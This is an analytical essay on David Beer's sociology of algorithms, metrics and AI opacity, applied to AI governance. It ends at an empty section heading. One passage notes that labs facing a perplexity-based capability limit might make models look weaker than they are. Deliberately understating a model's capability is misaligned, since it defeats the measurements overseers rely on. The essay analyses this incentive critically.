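# David Beer on algorithmic power and what his work means for AI governance

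## Algorithmic power as code and as an idea

David Beer is a professor of sociology at the University of York, in England, who studies the role of data, metrics and algorithms in the exercise of power. He came to the subject through music. According to his staff profile, *Professor David Beer*, he completed a PhD on digital music cultures in 2006 and became a lecturer at York in 2008. His early books include *New Media* (2008), written with Nick Gane, *Popular Culture and New Media* (2013) and *Punk Sociology* (2014). He has since written about measurement in *Metric Power* (2016), data analytics in *The Data Gaze* (2019) and automated ways of knowing in *The Tensions of Algorithmic Thinking* (2023). He has also published books on the late work of the German sociologist Georg Simmel (2019) and, with Benjamin Jacobsen, on social media and memory (2021). White Rose Research Online lists several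 recent articles he wrote with Alison Wallace, Roger Burrows and others about algorithms in private renting.

Beer also leads York's part in the Leverhulme Centre for Algorithmic Life, a research centre at Durham University led by the political geographer Louise Amoore. He convenes its research cluster on data, according to the centre's *David Beer*. The centre is one of three that won grants of up to £10 million over ten years in a competition, according to Durham University's *Durham to launch Leverhulme Centre for Algorithmic Life* (2025).

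Algorithms became a main theme of Beer's work with "Power through the algorithm?", a 2009 article in the journal *New Media & Society*. The article was about the participatory web, the sites that ran on material their users supplied. Beer focused on the software that sorted this material and determined what users saw, mostly without their noticing. Much of the discussion of these sites at the time was about democracy and empowered users.

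Kitchin (2017), in *Thinking critically about and researching algorithms*, gives the usual computer science definition of an algorithm as a set of defined steps that processes instructions or data to produce an output. Beer's definition is looser. He calls algorithms the "decision-making parts of code", and he wants sociologists to study them together with the people and organisations that produce and use them. His phrase doesn't distinguish one kind of program from another, but it covers both hand-written rules and modern AI models, whose behaviour comes from numbers fitted to data rather than from steps somebody wrote down.

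Beer also uses the term "discourse" from the French philosopher Michel Foucault, who meant by it the practices of speaking and writing that determine how things are classified and which statements are accepted as true. In a passage that Beer quotes, Foucault describes these practices as "intermediary between words and things". Someone who studies discourse in this sense looks at what made a way of talking possible and what changed because of it, rather than at a speaker's hidden meaning.

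### The argument of the 2017 paper

*The Social Power of Algorithms* (2017) is a short editorial introduction to a special issue of the journal *Information, Communication & Society*. Beer opens with a television drama, *Casual*, whose hero Alex runs a dating site and can't stop tinkering with its matching algorithm. By the second season the company is in trouble because the algorithm works too well. Customers find lasting partners and leave, so the prospective buyers want it made less predictive. Beer takes the story as a sample of how people have come to imagine algorithms, as hidden and almost irresistible. (It is also a neat case of a business aim reaching into code, though he doesn't dwell on that.)

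The rest of the paper has two parts, and the first is about the power of code. Beer groups the research on this under three issues, beginning with how human and machine agency mix. Much of the worry about algorithms is that they take decisions away from people or leave them less discretion. Beer shares some of this worry but warns that it is easy to exaggerate. Designers build their own aims into a system and staff interpret its output, and he is not certain that "agency" is the right word for this mix of human and machine influence.

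Beer then turns to decisions about people. Organisations build algorithms into their structures, and the outputs affect how people are treated or judged and what opportunities they get. His examples are other contributors' papers. Karen Yeung writes on the "hypernudge", a prompt that uses large amounts of data to steer behaviour before a person has made up their mind. Tarleton Gillespie uses search results for the name of the US politician Rick Santorum to show that people who understand a ranking system can shape material to suit it.

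The remaining issue is sorting, ordering and prediction. A feed or search page shows some things and hides others, and over time it may narrow what a person sees to more of the same. Beer cites Bernhard Rieder's point that sorting techniques build on categories people already use, so an old classification can persist in a new system.

Beer's second and more original argument is that the notion of the algorithm, as it circulates in talk and writing, has power of its own. People invoke it to persuade, because calling a decision algorithmic suggests that it is neutral, efficient and objective, and this helps to get more algorithmic systems adopted. He thinks this persuasive force can exist at least partly separately from any actual code. In *The embedded power of algorithms*, an earlier openDemocracy article about Facebook's experiment with the emotional tone of news feeds, he predicted that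 people would be persuaded by being told there is too much information to manage without algorithmic help.

Beer connects algorithms as code with algorithms as an idea by drawing on Foucault, who argued in lectures in 1976 that power cannot work without producing statements that pass as true. Beer suggests that algorithms produce such truths in two ways. First, a score or ranking marks a person as risky, or a song as suited to someone's taste, and others act on that label until it becomes a social fact. Second, talk about algorithms establishes calculation as the right way to settle a question.

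Beer's argument about the power of code rests on many case studies by other people. He has almost nothing apart from *Casual* and Foucault to support his argument about the power of the algorithm as an idea. He offers no procurement document, sales pitch or survey showing that the word "algorithm" persuades anyone. He calls his own argument tentative and cursory, and it is best read as a proposal for research.

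### PageRank, by both routes

Beer's most familiar example is PageRank, the algorithm that Larry Page and Sergey Brin developed in 1998 and built Google's search engine on. He mentions it early, as an unusually famous algorithm that uses a model of "authority" to judge importance, but doesn't develop the example further. Extending it makes the distinction between algorithms as code and as an idea easier to keep in mind.

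The arithmetic is short. In its standard form, the score of a page *p* is

PR(*p*) = (1 − *d*)/*N* + *d* × Σ PR(*q*)/L(*q*)

where *N* is the number of pages, *d* is a constant usually set at 0.85, the sum runs over every page *q* that links to *p*, and L(*q*) is the number of links going out of *q*. A page with a score of 0.06 and three outgoing links therefore passes 0.02 to each page it links to, before the multiplication by *d*. Links from high-scoring pages that link to little else are worth the most.

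The formula is public and not especially hard, but it contains a decision about the social world: that a link is an endorsement, and that endorsements from well-endorsed pages should count for more. Its outputs make this decision true in practice, because the page at the top becomes the working authority on its subject. People who find it there link to it, which raises its score. Beer calls such processes recursive, meaning that outcomes feed back into the system that produced them.

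Algorithms can also have power through the way people talk about them. Suppose a council buys software to rank applications for a service, and a manager defends the purchase by saying that an algorithm will do the ranking, as Google's does. The software may share no code with PageRank, Google's ranking algorithm, and perhaps nobody in the room has seen the code for either. The comparison still persuades people because "algorithm" has come to mean a system that is faster and fairer than a committee. An audit of PageRank or of the council's software would not detect this effect.

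### Code, setting and who must answer

Beer thinks it is probably a mistake to study what an algorithm does apart from its social setting. He argues that designers model algorithms on some vision of the world and with outcomes in mind, often commercial ones, and that people then live with the results and adjust to them, which leads to new versions of the code. An analyst who isolates the code from this loop is therefore studying something different.

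Beer's argument has a fairly direct implication for algorithmic accountability, though he doesn't put it in these terms. Algorithmic accountability means that those who build or use an automated system must explain its decisions to someone able to judge them and impose consequences. Inspecting code is necessary, and Beer says plainly that researchers must keep looking inside the black box. But inspection alone doesn't show what the designers were trying to achieve, how the institution uses the output, or what claims persuaded it to adopt the system.

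From 2015, the Dutch state and local authorities used a system called SyRI to flag people on benefits for possible fraud investigations. They ran it only in neighbourhoods with high rates of poverty, crime and unemployment. Someone who audited only the risk model could have missed this decision about where to use the system.

Beer's account does less well against a full definition of accountability. The political scientist Mark Bovens gives the standard definition in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*. He defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, in which the actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. In the Dutch case, the state was the actor, a court was the forum, and the consequence was that the court overturned the legislation behind SyRI.

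Beer doesn't say who the actor is. It could be the coders, the firms that employ them or the organisations that buy the product, among others. He also names no forum and says nothing about consequences. He does lengthen the list of things that somebody ought to explain, which is a real contribution to one part of the definition. It would be unfair to blame a short editorial for not designing a complaints procedure, but a regulator would not learn from it whom to summon.

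Johnson, an ethicist at the University of Virginia, draws on accountability theory to make a similar complaint about code. Johnson argues that public debate focuses on algorithms and their opacity, and so relies on too narrow an idea of accountability, which is a social practice made up of actors, forums, and shared beliefs and norms. This account keeps Beer's point about the setting and includes the parties he leaves out.

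### Does an algorithm hold power at all?

The sharpest challenge to Beer came from a paper in his own special issue, Neyland and Möllers's *Algorithmic IF … THEN rules and the conditions and consequences of power* (2016). They scrutinise the phrase "social power" from his introduction and name his 2009 article among the works that treat algorithms as powerful agents. They follow the French sociologist Bruno Latour in seeing power as an effect rather than a cause. In their view, power comes from associations of people, objects, documents and routines that somebody has to keep working together, and an algorithm has no power on its own.

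Their evidence comes from two three-year projects to build video surveillance software. In one, the software was supposed to spot abandoned luggage in an airport. Its rule was that if a luggage-shaped object is more than a set distance from a human-shaped object for longer than a set time, then it sends an alarm. The team had to work constantly to get the "if" part to happen at all, although the rule looks decisive on paper. They had to model what luggage and people look like to a camera, as well as cleaners' trolleys and signposts. Live tests went badly, which the team attributed to crowds, reflective floors and uneven light.

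A few weeks later the same system passed a live demonstration in front of its funders. The team had chosen a quiet time and a part of the terminal with matt grey tiles, away from natural light, and had left a bag of a suitable shape where no pillar would hide it. The funders knew that parts of the event were staged. The other project's demonstration failed when a professor "stole" a painting in front of police and industry representatives and no alarm went off.

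This is a persuasive correction to imprecise talk about powerful algorithms. Someone who read only the luggage rule would learn nothing about the grey tiles. But I would be more careful about extending the argument.

Both systems were prototypes that barely worked, and Neyland and Möllers leave systems in established daily use to future research. A search engine also needs constant maintenance, but its influence over which websites get readers is stable enough that it is reasonable to say "Google has power over publishers".

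The idea of associations lengthens the list of people who might have to answer for a result, since the airport's security manager and the consultants who ran the project helped to produce it as much as the programmers did. But it also lets each of them blame someone else. Describing these associations doesn't settle which actor must answer, as Bovens's definition of accountability requires.

Beer partly concedes the main point at the end of the 2017 paper. He admits that its title created "something of a problem", because it suggests that algorithms hold power when the better question is how power operates through them. He had already used "through" in the title of the 2009 article, with a question mark, so this is not a complete reversal. But he didn't change the earlier pages of the 2017 paper, where he locates the power of algorithms "in their ability to make choices", so the paper contains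 both views.

### How to study it, and what users believe

Beer explains what deserves study but says little about how to study it. In an article in the same issue, Kitchin provides much of this missing guidance by describing six methods and frankly discussing the shortcomings of each.

| Method | What it can show | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the code | How rules turn inputs into outputs, and how they changed between versions | Code is often a tangle, and the reader loses sight of its setting |
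| Writing code and reflecting on it | The judgement calls in turning a task into rules | Subjective, and seldom about systems that affect many people |
| Reverse engineering from inputs and outputs | Which factors seem to matter | Gives only fuzzy glimpses, and companies block automated probes |
| Interviewing or observing coders | Aims, disputes and constraints | Companies may refuse access, and existing studies say little about the algorithms themselves |
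| Studying the wider apparatus of documents, tenders, laws and finance | Why anyone chose automation, and how its promoters describe it | A large job, better suited to a team |
| Watching the system in use | How people adapt to it, resist it or repurpose it | Results depend on the situation observed |

Beer's notion of the algorithm belongs in the fifth row, where Kitchin recommends analysing company documents and promotional material for how people imagine and describe algorithms. Kitchin treats these descriptions as one source of evidence among several, while Beer makes them half of his subject. Kitchin also points out, as Beer does not, that a company such as Google or Facebook may run dozens of versions of an algorithm at once, so an inspector could examine a version that was never used on the person complaining.

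Bucher (2017), in *The algorithmic imaginary*, asks what ordinary users think algorithms are. Over nine months in 2014 and 2015, Bucher searched Twitter for remarks about Facebook's algorithm, wrote to 47 of the people who had made them, and interviewed 25 by email. Bucher uses "algorithmic imaginary" to mean the ways people imagine and experience algorithms, and what those imaginings lead them to do. Michael, a musician, believed that a post would lose visibility unless it quickly got many likes, so he chose his wording and which evenings to post with that in mind. Lucas went out of his way to like and comment on friends' posts so that more people would see them.

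Bucher's study supports Beer by supplying a mechanism his account lacks. Users' beliefs about Facebook's algorithm change how they behave, and because the system learns from their behaviour, the idea of the algorithm also affects the code. But the study counts against Beer's claim that people largely trust algorithms for their precision and objectivity. Bucher's users called the algorithm creepy, crappy and a joke. Bucher chose people who had tweeted about it, so the sample leans towards the annoyed. Even so, their reactions give a reason to think that managers and buyers find the notion of the algorithm more persuasive than the people subject to it do, a possibility Beer's paper doesn't consider.

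### Who has used the paper

Routledge republished the special issue as a book edited by Beer. The 2009 article still has an audience, and Hsu and Everuss devote an episode of their sociology podcast to it, *David Beer's Power through the Algorithm*. More papers cite Beer's work than make substantive use of it. Neyland and Möllers test his claim against two systems and reject part of it. Kitchin cites the 2009 article once, in brackets, as a reference for "algorithmic governance". Bucher draws on the 2013 book, mainly for the remark that algorithms define what "finds us". All three papers were written for Beer's own special issue, so they provide little evidence of how widely the 2017 paper was used afterwards.

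There is little evidence that Beer's 2017 paper has been used outside universities. Kozlowska (2021), a sociologist on Microsoft's Ethics & Society team, summarized an article from the special issue for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, but it was Bucher's article. No known law, regulator's guidance or government framework builds on Beer's paper. Researchers on algorithmic accountability have mostly worked from Bovens, whose definition at least specifies the parties an official needs to identify.

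## Metrics and claims about what AI can do

In his 2017 paper, Beer described scores and rankings as one way in which algorithms produce accepted truths. His earlier book *Metric Power* (2016) covers many kinds of measurement, from government statistics to the numbers people attach to friendship online. Beer uses "metric power" to mean the power that people and organisations exercise through measurement, the circulation of its results, and the effect of those results on what others can do.

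### Measurement, circulation and possibility

Measurement, the first part of the account, covers what people make countable. Counting requires categories and units, and anything that doesn't fit them tends to be overlooked. Circulation covers where the numbers go and who acts on them there. Possibility covers what the numbers enable or prevent. They help determine whom an organisation values or even notices, and they can make a new inequality look justified.

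Williams (2016), reviewing the book in *Book review*, discusses software from the company Northpointe that scores how likely a suspect in the United States is to reoffend. Williams doesn't sort the case into Beer's three parts, but it contains all of them. The measurement is a 137-part questionnaire, filled in partly from criminal records and partly from suspects' own answers. The circulation is the spread of the scores to new uses, which Williams calls mission creep. Courts came to use them to guide the length of sentences as well as the support that people get on probation. The possibility is the extra time that someone may spend in prison.

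Beer connects metrics to neoliberalism, which in his field means roughly the project of organising more and more of society as a market-like competition. He argues that this competition spreads through metrics, because nobody can compete without some way of telling who is ahead. Firms have prices and profits for this, but university departments mostly don't, so anyone who wants departments to compete must first give them something like publication counts or a league table. Beer writes from experience, as an academic whose own output is measured this way.

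Competition requires measurement, but much measurement is unrelated to markets. Soviet planners set numerical targets for factories, and Beer traces modern metrics to the government records and statistics of nineteenth-century Europe. The presence of a metric is therefore weak evidence that neoliberalism led to its use.

Williams's main complaint is that *Metric Power* has very few cases. He works in medical genetics, and at first he was irritated and wondered how he could trust Beer without evidence. He then decided that the omission was probably part of the point, because Beer describes a culture in which people lose interest in whatever nobody has quantified. That reading is too generous, because a case doesn't have to be quantitative. Neyland and Möllers's story of the airport luggage software has hardly any statistics and is still good evidence. Beer could have followed one league table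 from the committee that designed it to the people who changed their work because of it.

Williams also asks who is driving all this measurement, who benefits, and how anyone can resist without knowing what they are resisting. Beer answers in the book that the agendas behind these systems are "hard to unravel". That may well be true of companies that keep their methods secret, but regulators need specific people or organisations to contact, and the term "neoliberalism" doesn't identify any. The 2017 paper has the same gap.

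Beer more or less agrees with Williams about resistance. In his discussion with Smith in *Data Quirks and Impressions* (2020), he called it one of the questions that *Metric Power* opens up, and said he had wanted the book to raise questions more than to make definitive statements. He said resistance is difficult because the social world already runs on data, and because the promises attached to data keep attracting people who can see the problems. He included himself, since he likes getting a better Spotify playlist. Beer thus explains why people give in but offers no advice to anyone who would rather not. His later interviews about algorithms in private renting partly address the complaint about cases.

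### The data imaginary

Beer studied the promises attached to data in *The Data Gaze* (2019) and in the article *Envisioning the power of data analytics* (2018). He uses the term "data imaginary" for the promises and ideals that help data analytics spread. For the article, he read the public marketing material of 34 analytics companies in late 2015. He took 28 of them from two magazine lists of companies to watch and found the other six through Google, where he thought a buyer would probably start. He found six recurring promises in the material.

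| Quality | What the companies promised | A phrase from their marketing |
|---|---|---|
| Speedy | Answers in real time, with no delay between gathering data and acting on it | "Break the speed limit at your desk" |
| Accessible | Anyone can be an analyst, anywhere, with little training | "self-service" |
| Revealing | The software digs out value that the organisation didn't know it had | "gold mine" |
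| Panoramic | A complete view of the organisation and its competitors | "360-degree view" |
| Prophetic | Forecasts that arrive early enough to act on | "Future-proof your organization" |
| Smart | Software that teaches itself and makes its users cleverer | "self-learning" |

Speed was the most prominent of these, and Beer (2017) devoted a separate article to it, *The data analytics industry and the promises of real-time knowing*, based on the same number of companies. The promises also rely on fear. In a summary of the book's argument, Beer wrote that the industry first presents customers with an inadequacy, such as being slow or out of touch, and then offers analytics as the cure. He thinks this pushes back what he calls data frontiers, so that analytics enters places that had managed without it and organisations that already use it come to use more.

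The 2017 paper on algorithms included no sales pitches, a weakness this research repairs by including dozens. But the pitches show only what sellers wrote. Beer interviewed no buyers, so he has little support for his conclusion that no analytics would be in use without the promises. He also doesn't count how many companies made each promise. He describes terms like "self-service" as frequent, and for that term he cites six of the 34 companies.

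In the 2020 interview, Beer said that the promises of perfect decisions and perfectly efficient organisations will never come true, and compared them to a horizon that people keep walking towards. The promises still change what people do now, because an organisation that believes in the perfect version will install a cruder one in the meantime. One of his examples of a cruder version is a personalised television advert that addressed him by name and tried to sell him fence paint, although he has no fence.

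The comparison with a horizon suits promises of perfection, which nobody could keep, better than it suits specific promises. In 2015 the claim that untrained people could be their own data analysts was mostly sales talk. Today someone who has never written a formula can give a spreadsheet to an AI model, ask a question in ordinary English and often get a usable answer. Beer treats both kinds of promise alike because he examines how they persuade people, not whether the seller can deliver.

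### What AI sounds like

Ideas about AI also reach people through sound. Chubb and Beer (2023), in *Establishing counterpoints in the sonic framing of AI narratives*, studied ten documentaries about AI, including *Coded Bias* and *AlphaGo*, and interviewed five people who had worked on the sound of such films. They borrowed the musical term "counterpoint", the combination of independent melodies, and treated the human and the machine as two lines in one piece.

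They distinguish four ways of combining the lines. Human and machine may have separate sounds of equal weight, or one line may dominate, as when strings swell over the factory robots in the BBC's *Hyper Evolution*. Several sounds may also be set against one. The same series gives a humanlike robot called Erica a gentle cello, then switches to a pounding synthesiser when the narration turns to Western fears of robots. Finally, the sounds may blend, as when one designer used insect noises for pictures of brain activity to blur the distinction between technology and biology.

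Chubb and Beer found that some of these soundtracks reinforce familiar stories of menace. The people who made the soundtracks knew how much influence they had. One called film music manipulative and said this brought a responsibility to use it carefully, and another worried that a film was becoming too gloomy. But Chubb and Beer didn't test the films on an audience, so the study doesn't show that the music changed what viewers believe.

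A forecast can be extreme and still be correct, which complicates Chubb and Beer's aim of getting away from extremes of hope and fear. They give the example of Elon Musk warning the British prime minister about killer robots in 2023. The ominous soundtrack is not evidence that AI is dangerous or that it is safe.

### A yardstick for limiting AI

In November 2026 OpenAI's leaders proposed using a measurement to restrain AI development. Beer has not written about the proposal, so the analysis applying his three parts to it is not his.

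Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers should compare their models by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, and use it to inform shared safety standards. Eight days later, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called on AI labs to agree on limits to how capable superintelligence may become, with safeguards in place before each increase in capability, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. Jared Kaplan, the chief science officer of OpenAI's rival Anthropic, replied on 4 December.

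**Measurement.** A language model reads a text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time and gives a probability to each possible next token. Its perplexity on a text of *N* tokens is

perplexity = exp( −(1/*N*) × Σ ln *p*ᵢ )

where *p*ᵢ is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A model that gives every correct token a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4, and is about as unsure as someone choosing among four equally likely options. Lower is better. Researchers usually report the logarithm of this number, which they call the loss.

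The measure describes only the raw model at the end of pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict a very large body of text. Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that the measure doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches a model to solve science problems, write code and behave well. Lorica (2026) gives an example in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*. The OpenAI models GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss, but their capability scores were 127 and 149, and much of the difference came from reinforcement learning.

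OpenAI measured its models on a fixed sample of its own code, so another lab's figure for different text would not be comparable. Figures per token also depend on how each lab splits text into tokens. A limit shared by all labs would therefore require them to test on the same text and keep it out of their training data.

**Circulation.** Within two days of the figures' publication, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) had analysed them in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. They found that the loss had fallen by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year since then, roughly seven times as fast. If the loss is measured in natural logarithms, as is usual, the annual fall in perplexity rose from about 2% to about 14%. Twelve days after Pachocki's essay, Kaplan published Anthropic's own curve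 in return.

Details can get lost when a number is passed from one source to another. Cotra and colleagues say that the test text was OpenAI's code, whereas Lorica's short summary mentions only "unseen data", which sounds much more general. The number's purpose also changed, from forecasting within labs how strong a model would be to possibly serving as an industry limit. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool but sees drawbacks in basing a limit on it.

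**Possibility.** As Kaplan describes the plan, labs would adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements. Each lab would promise not to cross a limit until it had reached a set milestone in its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour. These measurements would thus help determine which models a company may build, and when.

Lorica summarises a post in which Kaplan warns that a limit on pretraining would give labs a reason to get more out of reinforcement learning, which brings its own alignment problems. Labs could also use the waiting time to find better ways to train. Sociologists call this kind of response reactivity, a term Beer takes from Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder, who use it for the way people change their behaviour because somebody is measuring them. Companies normally want good scores, but a lab close to a limit would want its model to look worse at prediction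 than it is.

There is still a reasonable case for using perplexity as a measure. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, calls it a good candidate for one measure among several. He also quotes a METR commentator who thinks it is much better than counting computing power alone, because AI research now seems to be speeding up largely through more efficient use of that power. A limit on computing power would miss those gains, but perplexity would reflect at least some of them.

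This case fits poorly with Beer's link between metrics and competition, because the people proposing the metric want to slow a race down. Competition remains, since Pachocki admits that publishing the figures shows rivals more clearly where OpenAI stands. But this use of measurement doesn't spread competition, and Beer's thesis doesn't lead one to expect such a use.

Williams asks who drives measurement and how to resist it, and both questions have unusually clear answers here. Pachocki, Altman and Brockman promoted the number, and the most effective resistance came from Kaplan, who runs science at a competitor and had his own curve to publish. Someone without access to a lab's internal data could hardly have made the same reply. Beer's three parts draw attention to this inequality. Kaplan didn't need them to see that a limit would push labs towards reinforcement learning, because he knows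 how labs train models.

### Calling AI "Super Intelligence"

On 29 September 2026, a US executive order told federal agencies to refer to AI as "Super Intelligence". The law firm Arnold & Porter explained in *What's In A Name?* (2026) that the order did not change the legal definition. Beer hasn't written about the order, but it is a nearly pure example of his argument that the notion of an algorithm has power apart from the code. The order changed what agencies call AI without immediately changing the software they use or the legal duties that depend on the definition.

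In AI research, superintelligence usually means a system far more capable than any human. An official who follows the order now has to use the word even for a program that sorts post. Beer's argument suggests that this usage will make ordinary software easier to sell to agencies and harder for staff to question. It could also cause confusion about policy. When Altman and Brockman ask for limits on superintelligence, they mean extremely capable future systems, but a reader used to the government's vocabulary could think they mean all AI.

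These predictions could be wrong. The Facebook users Bucher interviewed thought the algorithm was creepy or a joke, and civil servants may feel the same about a grand name for a chatbot. A researcher could test the predictions by comparing what agencies bought, and how they justified it, before and after the order.

### When the claim is true

Claims about what AI can do are sometimes correct, but Beer's approach has no step for checking whether they are. The Remote Labor Index shows why this matters. In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika and colleagues (2025) gave AI agents freelance projects that clients had paid for and counted how often the result was at least as good as a human professional's. In October 2025 the best agent managed 2.5%. In November 2026 Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Fable 5.2 had reached 41.3%.

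In 2025, the numbers would have supported someone who analysed talk of AI freelancers purely as an imaginary, but a year later that analysis would have been badly out of date. Beer says that the promises he studies won't always match what organisations really do with data, but he doesn't claim that they are false. Still, a reader of his work could easily come away thinking that explaining why a claim is persuasive also debunks it. Even though Anthropic gains from a high score on the index, the score is high because the model completes the work.

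Whether a score is accurate and whether it justifies a decision are separate questions. Suppose a publisher cites the 41.3% as a reason to stop hiring freelance designers. The figure is accurate, but it also means that the agent fell short on almost three projects in five, and somebody has to notice which ones. It doesn't show how well the agent would do on the publisher's own work, or what the publisher owes the designers. The Northpointe scores have problems with both accuracy and use. Williams reports that ProPublica journalists checked the predictions of future crime and found that only 61% were right. Better predictions would not have settled whether a judge should lengthen a sentence because of a crime that nobody has committed yet.

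The two questions do affect each other in one way that Beer's work helps to explain. Once money or permission depends on a number, people start trying to change the number itself, and it becomes a less reliable measure. Perplexity has remained a good measure of progress while many benchmarks have become obsolete, probably in part because no lab has, until now, needed permission to lower it.

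## Whether AI can be explained, and the contrast with technical AI safety

A perplexity score measures how well a model predicts text, but not how the model does it. Beer is interested in that gap. In *The Tensions of Algorithmic Thinking* (2023), he examines what automated systems make known and what they leave unknown. In an article from the same year, he predicted that people will understand AI less as it becomes more important.

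### Two tensions

Beer places algorithmic thinking on two axes. One runs from the human to the humanless, depending on how much people take part in a decision, and the other from the known to the unknown. Systems keep moving along both. In the book's *Conclusion* (2023), Beer doubts that anyone can completely understand algorithms, because they are too varied and change too fast to map. He therefore studies the forces that pull on them.

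The chapters follow these movements through particular cases. Blockchain, a shared record that is very hard to alter, inspires trust in art markets and smart homes because it seems to keep people from interfering. Another chapter covers efforts to bring people back as quality control. Social media feeds and workplace surveillance extend what organisations can know. In *(Dreaming of) Super Cognizers and the Stretching of the Known* (2023), Beer also draws on Annette Markham's analysis of eight public engagement experiments. Markham's participants could criticise technology capably when prompted, but they still treated its future as more or less fixed.

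The most abstract chapter is about "nonknowledge", a term the French writer Georges Bataille used for what people encounter at the limits of knowledge. Beer applies it to the unknowns that machine learning creates while it produces knowledge. To take an example that isn't his, a bank's model may predict who will default better than any loan officer, but leave the bank less able to explain why it refused someone a loan.

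Beer described the origin of this idea in *The suspension of the will to know* (2022), a post for his newsletter The Fragment. It began with a remark in a Financial Times article that nobody could fully explain neural networks. He then drew on Simmel's point, in an essay on secrecy, that confidence depends on a balance between what people know and what they don't. Beer concluded that a desire to automate, which he calls the "will to automate", has replaced what Foucault called the "will to know". He admitted that the idea needed more sustained attention.

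Ural (2023), in *David Beer, The Tensions of Algorithmic Thinking*, reviews the book very favourably. Ural thinks that research on algorithms is short of theory and that Beer supplies some, along with a useful set of new terms, without being gloomy or celebratory. Ural comes closest to a reservation in saying that the book's audience is hard to define, but presents even this as praise. Florian Jaton reviewed the book in French in 2025.

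Ural doesn't address the main difficulty with Beer's two axes, which is knowing what would show him to be wrong. The axes have no units, and a model that finds tumours no radiologist can see, by means nobody can trace, moves towards the known and the unknown at once. Beer would call that a tension, which is fair, but if the scheme allows for such cases, it's hard to think of one that would count against it. His claim about the history of neural networks is easier to test.

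### Did researchers want opacity?

Beer made this claim for general readers in March 2023, in an article for The Conversation, *AI will soon become impossible for humans to comprehend*. A neural network is a program made of many simple connected units, and training adjusts the strength of the connections. Beer's argument goes roughly as follows:

1. Early builders of neural networks didn't understand how their own machines worked.
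2. They modelled the networks on the brain, which they didn't understand either.
3. They wanted systems that would organise themselves and adapt without instruction.
4. The field therefore pursued opacity from the start, and each added layer has deepened it.
5. Explainable AI will therefore get further away.

Beer calls the result "unknowability". He accepts that commercial secrecy and growing complexity contribute to it, but says it also comes from an ethos in which people take a more opaque system to be "more authentic and advanced".

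Beer has good evidence that the builders didn't understand their own systems. In 1956 the mathematician Jack Cowan visited Wilfred Taylor in London and saw a learning machine that Taylor had spent several years building by hand from analogue circuits. Taylor couldn't explain how it worked, and Cowan concluded that Taylor didn't really know. David Rumelhart had a similar experience with the models he and Jay McClelland built about two decades later. Rumelhart recalled that after many hours of tinkering, they understood neither why the models worked nor why they failed.

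But these stories don't show that anyone liked being baffled. Rumelhart was describing a failed attempt to understand, and Cowan wondered if there was "something fishy" about Taylor's machine. Beer reports that uncertainty about neural networks kept people sceptical of them in the 1960s. If opacity had made a system look advanced, it should have won these researchers admirers. Most of the quotations also come from interviews in the 1990s, when the speakers were recalling events from decades earlier.

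The comparison with the brain is weaker still as an explanation of opacity. Researchers borrowed a drastically simplified picture of a neuron, and its arithmetic fits on one line. A unit with two inputs computes

*h* = *f*(*w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + *b*)

where *x*₁ and *x*₂ are the inputs, *w*₁ and *w*₂ are the connection strengths, *b* is a constant, and *f* is a simple function, such as one that turns negative numbers into zero. With inputs of 3 and 1, strengths of 2 and −4 and a constant of 1, the unit's value is 6 − 4 + 1 = 3. Nobody can read off every connection in a living brain like this.

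Beer dwells on the phrase "hidden layers", which he finds mysterious. In a neural network, a hidden layer is a layer between the input and the output. Engineers call it hidden because the training data don't specify what its values should be. Anyone who has the model can print those values, but it is hard to know what any one of them stands for when there are millions and each may play a part in many different answers. *Is Artificial Intelligence Permanently Inscrutable*, in Nautilus, says that people can know everything about what a network is doing and still discern very little about how or why.

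The researchers Beer quotes did want self-organising systems, but for what the systems could do. Carver Mead thought machines had to adapt because the real world is too variable for fixed rules. Leon Cooper, whose 1994 prediction opens the chapter *The Presences of Nonknowledge* (2023), looked forward to machines that could reason and help people solve problems too complex for human minds. Teuvo Kohonen's "dream" of a self-organising system fits Beer's thesis worst, because he imagined a monitoring panel for aircraft and power stations that would let people see at once what condition the machine was in.

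Some early builders also worked hard to find out what their networks had learned. In 1991 Dean Pomerleau was training a network to steer a vehicle when the vehicle swerved at a bridge. He tested the network's responses to different images and found that it had been following the grass at the side of the road, which the bridge didn't have. Scientific American describes later researchers studying artificial networks in much the same way, as neuroscientists study brains.

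So Beer's evidence shows that researchers wanted working systems and went ahead without waiting to understand them, not that they pursued opacity. This is close to Ural's summary, which attributes mysterious decisions to designing machines to need little human intervention. The "will to automate" requires no more than this. Beer would have done better to base the 2023 article on the will to automate, which explains how a field full of curious people could keep producing things that nobody understood.

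### Opacity and accountability

Jenna Burrell's *How the machine 'thinks'* (2016) usefully separates three sources of opacity, each of which calls for a different response. Companies and states keep some systems secret, which a regulator can tackle by giving auditors access. Most people can't read code, so they need education or expert help. And large-scale machine learning produces models whose workings don't match the way people reason, so even an expert with full access may struggle to understand them. Beer's unknowability would add a fourth source, an ethos that values the unexplained. It is the hardest of the four to document, and he doesn't say what anyone should do about it.

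The philosopher M. Beatrice Fazi, whom Beer cites, explains experts' difficulty differently. Fazi (2021), in *Introduction*, describes explainability as a failure of translation. On this view, people and deep learning systems form abstractions so differently that they lack a common measure, as philosophers of science have said of rival theories. This account doesn't depend on what anyone wanted, and it makes a claim that research on the insides of models can test.

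Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford's argument in *Seeing without knowing* (2018) would apply even if the translation succeeded. They argue that seeing inside a system doesn't by itself make anyone accountable for it, and they list ten limits of transparency. Among these, disclosure achieves little if nobody has the power to act on it, an organisation can bury the important facts in a mass of data, and a system may have changed by the time anyone inspects it. They recommend looking across the whole arrangement of people and technology as well as inside the code. Their argument supports Beer's general approach better than his history of neural networks does, because it explains why the social setting would matter even if every model were perfectly clear.

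### Has AI become harder to explain?

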